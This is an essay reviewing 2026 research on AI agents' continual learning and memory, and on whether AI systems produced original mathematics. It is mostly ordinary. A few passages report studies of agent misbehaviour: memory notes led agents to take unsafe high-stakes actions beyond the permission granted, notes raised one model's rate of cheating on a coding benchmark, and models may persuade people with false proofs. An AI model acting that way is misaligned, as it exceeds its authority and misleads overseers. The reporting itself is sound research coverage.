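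He also argues that people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise, whereas a cache keeps details almost word for word. The reply is that a written rule is also a form of compression. For example, a note that a shop's database stores electronics prices in cents can replace hundreds of example rows. This argument works well for rules that fit into a sentence, but it is less convincing for skills that people struggle to put into words, such as telling a macrophage from a dot that resembles one.

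Patel's strongest objection is that a model loses what it learns in a session when the session ends. He estimates that companies spend 30% to 50% of their computing on serving users, and that almost none of this work improves the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never had an internship. Saved notes partly solve this problem, since a company can copy one agent's notes to a thousand others within minutes, which it can't do with an employee's experience. But confidentiality prevents most sharing between companies, and a note contains only what its writer thought to include.

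Companies can also train the next model on old sessions, but that changes the weights. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found in *CLaaS* that, on one task, updating the weights led to better transfer and less forgetting than learning from context.

### Measuring what experience adds

A system can score well without learning anything, because it may have been good at the task from the start. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each system twice, once with its memory intact and once reset before every question.

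gain = reward with memory − reward without memory

normalised gain = gain ÷ (maximum reward − reward without memory)

The researchers built six series of tasks, each with a hidden structure to discover. A series of ordinary test questions wouldn't work, because solving one competition problem usually reveals nothing about the next. Depending on the series, an agent fixes bugs in one codebase, tracks radio transmitters, estimates patients' survival, queries a database, plays poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, or forecasts furniture sales. Experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

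The database holds product reviews under obscure names, and stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent answers 40 questions. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries for each, and earns a higher reward for using fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned an average reward of 0.551 on this task with memory and 0.205 without it. The maximum reward is 1, so its gain of 0.346 was about 44% of the possible 0.795. This percentage is its normalised gain.

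Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard listed these averages across all six tasks in late November 2026. A reward of 0% matches GPT-5.4 without memory, and the gain compares each system with itself.

| Memory | Model | Reward | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Everything in context | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
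| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Everything in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.3% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14 |
| Everything in context | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2% | 15.5% | $8 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Codex, with compaction | GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 12.0% | $27 |
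| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 8.1% | $13 |
| Everything in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −7.6% | 3.6% | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. The top results in the table support this, but Mem0 gained more than plain context with GPT-5.4, and the notepad was better on both measures with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The margins of error are also wide. There is clearer evidence that an elaborate memory system is often a waste of money. ACE cost more than three times as much as plain context with the same model and gained less than half as much.

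In *SCLATE* (2026), all ten models scored higher with every memory setup tested than with no memory. But adding a separate memory system alongside the harness's own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the best sales forecasts of any system. At poker, however, its notes greatly hurt its performance: it earned 115 with the notepad, compared with 317 when it started fresh before every hand. Sonnet 4.6 earned 340 with everything in context.

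The longest series had only 120 short problems. In his talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), Asawa said these medium-length tasks may have been too short to show the limits of plain context. A job that lasts months would be a harder test.

### Forgetting, ignoring and refusing to update

In the sales task, one agent received a score of 0.945 and decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. It changed its forecast to about 228 a year for the next five years. The score fell to 0.936, so the agent decided the new forecast was too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580. A sensible forecaster would have tried something between the two forecasts. The agent had both results in its history but reacted only to the latest.

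Another agent failed to use evidence it had already seen. It worked through 20 medical studies, estimating survival for the same 36 groups of patients each time. No single study measured everything, so the agent needed evidence from earlier ones. At the fifteenth study, it didn't recognise that earlier evidence applied to 28 of the groups. It dismissed them as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimate.

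In the database task, agents also often formed a mistaken idea early and kept it even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. More storage wouldn't fix this, and could make it worse by preserving the mistake.

Splitting a model's instructions into separate sets may reduce forgetting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, showed that repeatedly rewriting one set of instructions causes forgetting, much as retraining a network does. Rewriting a model's instructions for biology questions lowered its score on financial questions by 25.1 points. When the researchers let the model keep up to 50 separate sets, that loss shrank to 1.6 points. Under this system, a revision has to improve performance on new examples without doing much worse on old ones. If it fails on the old examples, the system tries to revise another set or creates a new one.

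On the Continual Learning Bench tasks, this method scored 36.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 22.2 for plain context. A well-designed memory can therefore beat plain context, which is a strong baseline.

### Why notes can get worse with time

Patel's point about compression assumes that the learner compresses well. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with 19 ARC puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They showed the model the correct solutions and had it update its written lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

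The repeated rewriting caused the damage, because each revision can drop a useful detail or add a false rule, and the next revision builds on the result. The model also merged lessons from unrelated puzzles and left out the conditions under which a lesson applied.

The researchers then gave newer models full control of their notes over 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Best score with notes | Score at step 400 |
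|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Notes helped every model at first, but by the end only Sonnet 5 still scored higher than it did without memory. Agents did better when they could keep raw records of past problems instead of having to turn them all into lessons. But Zhang and colleagues don't think raw records can be the long-term answer, because the records grow without limit and are hard to combine into something new. This is close to Patel's own argument. Current models need abstraction to learn over long periods, but they can't yet do it reliably.

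A note can also be dangerous if it leaves out the conditions under which a lesson applies. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents saved notes about this, and 93% of the notes gave broader permission than the user had. In later simulations with much higher stakes, such as a large payment, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without memory, both did so in less than 1% of cases.

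Raw transcripts of the same chores usually did less harm, with rates of 10% to 60%, but they didn't solve the problem. An agent can overgeneralise when reading an accurate record as well as when writing an inaccurate note. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) similarly finds that a stored skill can help with one family of tasks and hurt performance on others, so an agent also has to decide when to use it.

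### Five assignments in a row

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a more demanding test based on professional work. It has 120 tasks from 89 roles, each with five levels that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's company uses an old version of a processor design, and the agent first lists the bug fixes that version lacks. It must later use that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt a fix, check security and write a notice for customers. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it doesn't reach count as failures.

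The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness, with the weights fixed. In one run, agents had one attempt at each level. In another, an agent that failed was told which category of requirement it had missed and could try once more.

| System | Levels passed, one attempt | Levels passed, with feedback and revision | Whole tasks finished, with feedback and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
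| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | 12.5% |

Feedback and revision raised the median system's result by 5.3 points. This is weak evidence of lasting learning, because an agent can succeed on a second attempt without learning anything it will use later.

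The low scores don't prove poor learning either. A level has about 27 requirements on average, and an agent must meet all of them. If it met each one 97% of the time, independently, it would pass only 44% of levels. Opus 5 passed 86% of the first levels with feedback. Of the second to fifth levels that it reached, it passed 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% respectively, with no steady decline. It finishes few tasks largely because it must pass five strict levels in a row.

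The researchers haven't repeated the exam with the agent's memory erased before each task, which they would need to do to isolate the effect of learning. The harness does affect performance, since the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in one harness and 16.8% in another, with feedback in both.

### From one research task to the next

Memory can help only if earlier tasks contain something useful for later ones. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compared series of coding, research and language tasks in which later tasks deliberately reused parts of earlier solutions with series that didn't guarantee such reuse. The series with planned reuse revealed clear differences between memory designs. In the other series, and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. An office job probably falls between the two, with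 some repeated work and some that only looks familiar.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave machine-learning research agents 30 minutes to build a good model for each dataset in a series of related ones. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, code and results from task to task, while another started each task without them.

The researchers measured the final result and search speed, which is the best score so far averaged over the 30 minutes. If two agents start at zero, and one jumps to 80 after six minutes and the other after 15, their search speeds are 64 and 40, a 24-point gap, even though their final results are the same.

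| Agent's model | Final score, starting fresh | Effect of memory on search speed | Effect of memory on final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Every agent worked faster with memory, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better results. Memory gave agents an average lead of 24 points a quarter of the way through, but only about one point at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from reaching a first working solution sooner. This is useful, but an agent can do it by reusing old code, without becoming a better researcher.

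In a smaller experiment, agents could carry over only written summaries of their earlier findings. Some received their own summaries and others got summaries from unrelated work. Relevant summaries gave three of the four models a better first solution but slowed their search afterwards and didn't reliably improve the final result. In one case, a very specific summary led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of model.

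Each series had only three to five tasks, and most comparisons used a single pair of runs. The strongest models already did well without memory, so they had less room to improve, which may partly explain their small gains.

### The models nobody has tested

The newest models on Continual Learning Bench's leaderboard are Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, both from spring 2026. Continual Learning Exam and the experiments by Qin and colleagues include Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the three has results for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so they can't show whether the leading models of December 2026 still have these weaknesses.

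There are some reasons to expect improvement. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning between moves, so it can use a long record very well when the rules stay the same. In another of Liang and colleagues' experiments, agents first rightly updated some outdated software tests. Their notes from this work raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a later coding benchmark from 29% to 74%, but hardly affected the newer Fable 5. However, after users complained about uncritical feedback, Fable 5's notes led it to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, up from at most 4%.

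## Have AI systems produced ideas that were not in their training data?

Critics who think a model can only recombine what it has read had a good example in October 2025. A manager at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to a report on SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions that he had missed.

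A year later, AI systems had solved hundreds of problems that really were open. The answers can't have come directly from the training data, because nobody had written them down. Critics can still argue that the training data contained all the ideas behind the answers, and whether they are right depends on what counts as a new idea.

### Results, methods and concepts

A mathematician can contribute a new result, a new method or a new concept. A result is a statement that nobody knew to be true. A method is a technique that others can use on other problems. A concept changes what people can think about. In the 1830s, for example, Évariste Galois's idea of a group let mathematicians study the symmetries of an equation instead of looking for a formula to solve it.

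The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted set of rules, as a chess player does with a new opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have thoughts that were impossible before.

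"Recombining" can mean many things. Every proof that a computer can check is a chain of permitted steps from shared axioms, so in a loose sense Andrew Wiles only recombined existing mathematics when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem. The objection that models only recombine what they have read must therefore mean something narrower if it is to separate them from people, such as that models can't find combinations far from those in their training data. That is a matter of degree, and it depends partly on how a model searches.

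### How checking adds what the text lacks

New text is easy to produce, since most long sentences have never been written before, but it is hard to produce something both new and correct. A checker helps by showing which of the model's proposals work, which is information the training data doesn't contain. Identifying the one success among a thousand proposals adds about ten bits of information.

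These small additions can accumulate. Suppose a better program needs ten changes, and the model proposes each one once in 1,000 attempts. It would make all ten at once only about once in 10^30 attempts. But if a checker can recognise each improvement separately and the system keeps it, the search takes about 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 attempts. The final program may look like nothing in the training data, although no single change was very surprising. The model still has to propose each change occasionally, a limit that also applies to reinforcement learning.

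Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, used a language model to search for solutions to mathematical problems, including one that resembles the card game Set. In Set, each card has four features with three possible values each, and players look for three cards that are all the same or all different on each feature. Mathematicians ask how many cards someone can lay out without any such triple. The answer is 20 for four features but unknown for eight. FunSearch gave the model some of its best programs so far for choosing the cards, asked for a better one, ran it, and kept it if it scored well. After about a million programs, it had found a layout of 512 cards for eight features, compared with the previous record of 496. People had chosen the problem, written the outline of the program and defined the score.

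AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, could rewrite much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. DeepMind tested it on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer on about three quarters of them and found a better one on about a fifth.

Both systems needed a score that rises with partial progress. A half-finished proof has no such score, so a reasoning model has to judge whether an approach is promising. Anthropic described one case in August 2026, when an unreleased version of Claude improved a bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The employee who prompted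 it was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, most points have four neighbours at distance 1, so there are about 2n pairs. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point away from the edge also has 16 others at a distance of √65, so shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 gives about 8n pairs at distance 1. Erdős used numbers that are the sum of two squares in even more ways, which makes the number of neighbours grow with n, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. He conjectured that no arrangement could give many more pairs.

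On 20 May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Researchers had given the conjecture to an internal model and left it to work unattended, according to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*. The model produced the mathematics in a single run. Nine mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a shorter version. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, contains that version and their comments.

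The proof starts by treating the points of a grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where i = √−1. Each number is specified by two whole numbers, a and b, so this number system has degree 2. A system that also includes √5 has members such as a + bi + c√5 + di√5, and has degree 4. Each of these numbers still marks a point on the flat surface.

The natural way to extend Erdős's idea is to pick one of these richer systems and take more and more points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, worked out that this gives the same count as Erdős's grid for any of these systems, so someone who tried it would see no sign that the choice mattered.

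The model instead kept the size limit on the numbers fixed and let the degree of the system grow. In a suitable series of systems, indexed by f, there are at most A^f points and at least B^f pairs, and B is larger than A. It follows that

number of pairs ≥ (number of points)^(ln B ÷ ln A)

If A were 100 and B were 110, the exponent would be 1.02 for every f. In the mathematicians' version, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture. B stays above A only if the points stay densely packed as the degree rises. A 1964 theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich provides systems with this property, and others had already used these systems to design error-correcting codes.

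The model reached a new result using mostly existing tools. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. An Ars Technica article that SoylentNews (2026) reprinted reached the same conclusion. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, thought the result showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". He had read the model's reasoning and found that the model spent most of it trying to refute the conjecture, which few experts would have done. The model quickly went through many ideas until it found the crucial one, then worked out the proof methodically.

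Bloom explained that people had missed the idea because finding it required someone to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect richer number systems to help, and know the relevant theory well enough to finish. Jacob Tsimerman had come close. He had looked for a counterexample in number systems of bounded degree and thought of letting the degree grow, but found that too daunting to pursue.

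Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it:

difficulty = 2^k + t

Here k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert needs once given them. The factor is 2^k because an expert without the hints could try every possible sequence of them. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, though a surprising one in this case. "Generalise the best known construction" is also short, and a hint about letting the degree grow would have helped with much of the rest. Gowers guessed that the total length of the hints was fairly small. On this view, models do well when the hints are short enough to find by patient search. He didn't expect to find anything that people can do and models can't do at all.

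### Three points that land in the same place

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches a tiny region. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map sends points near it to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points land in the same place, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map can undo the first.

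In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on X that the conjecture was false, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5. With u = 1 + xy, it sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

first = u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

second = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

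third = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For the second point, xy is −3/2 and u is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0.

The mathematician Terence Tao explained how this is possible in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and different pairs can give the same cubic:

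(t − 1) × (t² − 5t + 6) = (t − 2) × (t² − 4t + 3) = (t − 3) × (t² − 3t + 2)

So multiplication sends three inputs to one output. But if the cubic changes slightly, so that its roots move from 1, 2 and 3 to 1.01, 2.02 and 2.97, it is still clear which root belonged to the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible for small changes, as long as the two factors don't share a root. The resultant of the two factors is a number that is zero if they share a root, so Tao rules this out by fixing it at 1.

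A linear and a quadratic expression together have five coefficients. Fixing the resultant and one coefficient of the cubic leaves a three-dimensional surface inside a five-dimensional space. The conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, and a surface like this would usually be too curved to qualify. This one is equivalent to ordinary space because polynomial formulas convert any three numbers into a point on the surface and back again. Schoolchildren learn that a cubic can be factored in several ways, but finding a case in which the surface is equivalent to ordinary space is new. Tao calls this a miracle for which he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

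Mathematicians worked out this explanation afterwards, so it doesn't show how Claude found the map. Tao thinks it is highly unlikely that Claude used brute force. For the determinant to be constant, up to 1,329 coefficients must be zero, while three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Even if each of those 360 could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 combinations.

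The answer almost certainly wasn't in the training data either. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) reports that when Cook asked Claude about the conjecture a couple of days after the discovery, Claude's firm answer was that nobody had found a counterexample. People did contribute the question. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which confirmed the result with a proof-checking program, says the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map.

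### 4,000 problems at once

After the unit distance and Jacobian results, OpenAI reported results on many more open problems. In August, it reported that an internal version of Astra had solved ten major open problems, using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems.

*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and used about three hours of computing for each solution it found. The prompt included an instruction to resolve the problem even if it was "open". One result lowered the exponent that governs how fast the number of steps needed to multiply large tables of numbers grows, from about 2.37 to 2.25. Another was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, for which the model needed more than one prompt.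 The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said this second result would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal.

The best evidence for a new method in this release is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a network of points with a colour rule on each link, so that the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by guessing the colour of one point, following the links, and trying another colour if there is a contradiction. But if even a few rules can't be satisfied, one bad link can make all the colours after it wrong. Khot conjectured that it is then NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to check) to tell a network in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from one in which hardly any can.

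The proof has consequences for many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known method always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard, so researchers can stop looking for a better fast method unless they expect all NP-hard problems to turn out easy.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had tried to prove the conjecture for many years, said that the model's proof uses a completely new construction, according to her husband Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*. In such a proof, the construction is the method for turning a problem already known to be hard into a unique game. This is one expert's early judgment, but few people know better what others had tried. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

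### Proofs that no lucky example could supply

Gowers was relieved in May when he learned that the unit distance result was a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. A proof that Erdős was right would have disturbed him more, because it seemed to need a major new idea. Two results from November 2026 are proofs of the kind he had in mind.

The first is VP ≠ VNP, a question that goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 30-by-30 table, either quantity is a sum of about 2.7 × 10^32 products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only about 9,000 multiplications. The theorem establishes that the permanent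 has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

Proving this requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. One of Astra's ten results in August was a much weaker bound, on the order of n⁴/log n operations for formulas that compute the permanent, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the full statement, both with Lean versions. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called the result the most important in the field so far this year. Experts may need years to understand such proofs fully, according to the Romanian report *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, so it is too early to say how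 original the methods are.

The second is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. A formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than √x. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had accepted it. People also confirmed that the statement proved in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean cannot check.

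In March, Tao said a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unrelated areas. NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026) reports that Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, told AFP he didn't think any person had come close to this proof. These remarks suggest that the method is new. But The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Conrey had seen only Alpöge's notes, and that a first attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Most of that length probably has little to do with the ideas. Five days after the announcement, a 76,000-line Lean version appeared, less than half a percent of the original length.

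New concepts are harder to find. The unit distance proof uses objects that mathematicians have studied for decades, and the Jacobian counterexample can be explained with polynomials. Nobody has yet identified an idea in the Riemann proof that is comparable to Galois's groups.

### How much came from earlier human work?

In October, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rests on. OpenAI's model had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic who had worked on the problem with an Anthropic researcher suggested that the model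 might have drawn on his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies this.

The unit distance proof raises a similar problem. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, found that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related ideas. She would assume that a human author who left out those citations didn't know the earlier work. But a model has in some sense read all of it, so a missing citation doesn't show that it found the idea independently. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought the model's reasoning probably drew on papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna.

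This objection is a good argument for better citation, and it reduces how much of each proof counts as the model's own, but it doesn't show that the decisive step was in the training data. Hajir and his co-authors had proved more about these towers of number systems than the unit distance proof needs, but nobody had used the towers to place points on a flat surface. In Boden's terms, the model was creative by combination. The objection is even weaker for the Jacobian counterexample, because its ingredients are so elementary that generations of mathematicians had them too.

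### How much came from the person at the keyboard?

The work on the Riemann hypothesis is the strongest evidence that human guidance mattered. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the account given by Alpöge, who has a doctorate in number theory from Princeton. He says he steered Claude towards a simplified version of the problem and an argument by Sergei Stepanov. In 1969, Stepanov had given a new proof of a related theorem by constructing a function that would have too many zeros if the theorem were false. Claude suggested a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he hadn't yet mastered all the mathematical details when he announced the proof.

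Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The proof therefore does little to show that a model could have chosen the approach alone, but it is good evidence that Claude contributed ideas as well as labour.

Guidance explains much less about the other cases. Nobody helped with the unit distance proof between the prompt and the answer, and most of October's solutions also came from one prompt. The prompts did contain some information, since the person who chose the problem had judged it worth solving, and telling a model to resolve a problem discourages it from giving up. OpenAI made its full effort on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, and knowing that a solution exists is a useful hint. But such hints provide only a few bits of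 information, and an expert who received nothing else would still have nearly all the work to do.

### What about the failures?

Wood also warned that the unit distance result doesn't show how often models have claimed proofs that were wrong. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that Astra had tried and failed to solve other major problems in August. In October, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried.

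Selection can make a weak method look strong. If 4,000 people each guess the results of 12 coin tosses, one of them will probably get all 12 right. Similarly, choosing the best of 4,000 attempts adds only about 12 bits of information, the equivalent of 12 yes-or-no choices. A pages-long proof involves far more choices than that, so luck can't account for even one correct proof, let alone hundreds. Discarding Claude's 650 failed ideas in August added about nine bits. Mathematicians also discard most of their ideas, and journals don't publish failed attempts.

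The failures matter more to someone who needs an answer to one particular problem, because in October the model left about nine in ten problems unsolved. They also matter when nobody can easily tell a failure from a success. Wood expects that models will often find it easier to convince people with a false proof than to find a true one. Mathematicians can guard against this by checking proofs in Lean, but only about 45% of the October manuscripts came with code that Lean could check. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts without such code the next day because of a sign error.

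## Can they ask new questions and make discoveries where answers are slow to check?

In February 2026, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer told a worried student that he hadn't seen a language model produce "a genuinely new idea and/or concept", according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). After the proofs of the following months, many critics came to accept that models can answer hard questions, but they doubt that models can ask worthwhile ones.

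June Huh, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, distinguishes a "new result" from a "new direction of thought" in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Fields Medalist June Huh questions AI’s ability*. He drew the distinction when discussing OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which he said followed a line of inquiry people had already opened. He thinks the main reason to solve a great problem is to let people ask the next question.

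*From Solving to "Digesting"*, a mathematician's essay in Nautilus, gives the example of faster MRI scans. Patients used to have to lie still for half an hour or more. In the mid-2000s, a few researchers worked out how to rebuild the image from far fewer measurements, which had seemed impossible. The mathematician believes that current models wouldn't have known to ask the right questions, but doesn't describe any test of this.

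### When is it fair to raise the standard?

Less than a week after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a fellow researcher told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI can't be creative because no AI has come up with a question on a par with Riemann's. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) replies that critics keep moving the goalposts. He adds that a problem takes years to become that prestigious, while the best models have done independent mathematical research for less than a year.

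The point about prestige is the stronger of the two. Riemann mentioned his hypothesis in an 1859 paper on counting primes, and wrote that he had put aside the search for a proof because he didn't need one. Nobody in 1860 could have known how important the question would become. David Hilbert included it in his famous list of problems in 1900.

The complaint about moving goalposts doesn't always hold, because people sometimes have good reasons to change a test. Many once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching huge numbers of positions, so it was reasonable to stop using chess as a test. Raising a standard is harder to defend if the critic can't say what the old one failed to measure, or if hardly any people could meet the new one.

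Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote in 1938 that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it, so critics didn't invent the emphasis on questions to explain away the results of 2026. But almost no mathematician could meet the standard of asking questions as good as Riemann's. The newsletter The Ruffian points out that optimists answer every gap in AI's abilities with "not yet", which no evidence could refute.

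A more modest test is whether specialists choose to work on a question without knowing where it came from, and whether the answer helps with anything else. A much older kind of program has already passed the first part of this test. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti compared numerical properties of networks and proposed inequalities that held in all its examples. The mathematician Fan Chung published a proof of one of them in 1988.

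Questions are easy to generate but hard to choose among. Kit Yates gives an example in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*. A machine could prove that the square of any multiple of two is divisible by four, then that the square of any multiple of three is divisible by nine, and so on forever. Each theorem would be correct, but none after the first would add an idea.

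Training does little to help models choose important questions. Systems such as R-Zero reward the model that writes the questions for making them difficult. Engineers have no comparable measure of importance, which may depend on what other people do with an answer decades later. A reward model trained on experts' preferences could provide one, but the model writing the questions could learn to exploit those preferences.

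### Does anyone have to understand the answer?

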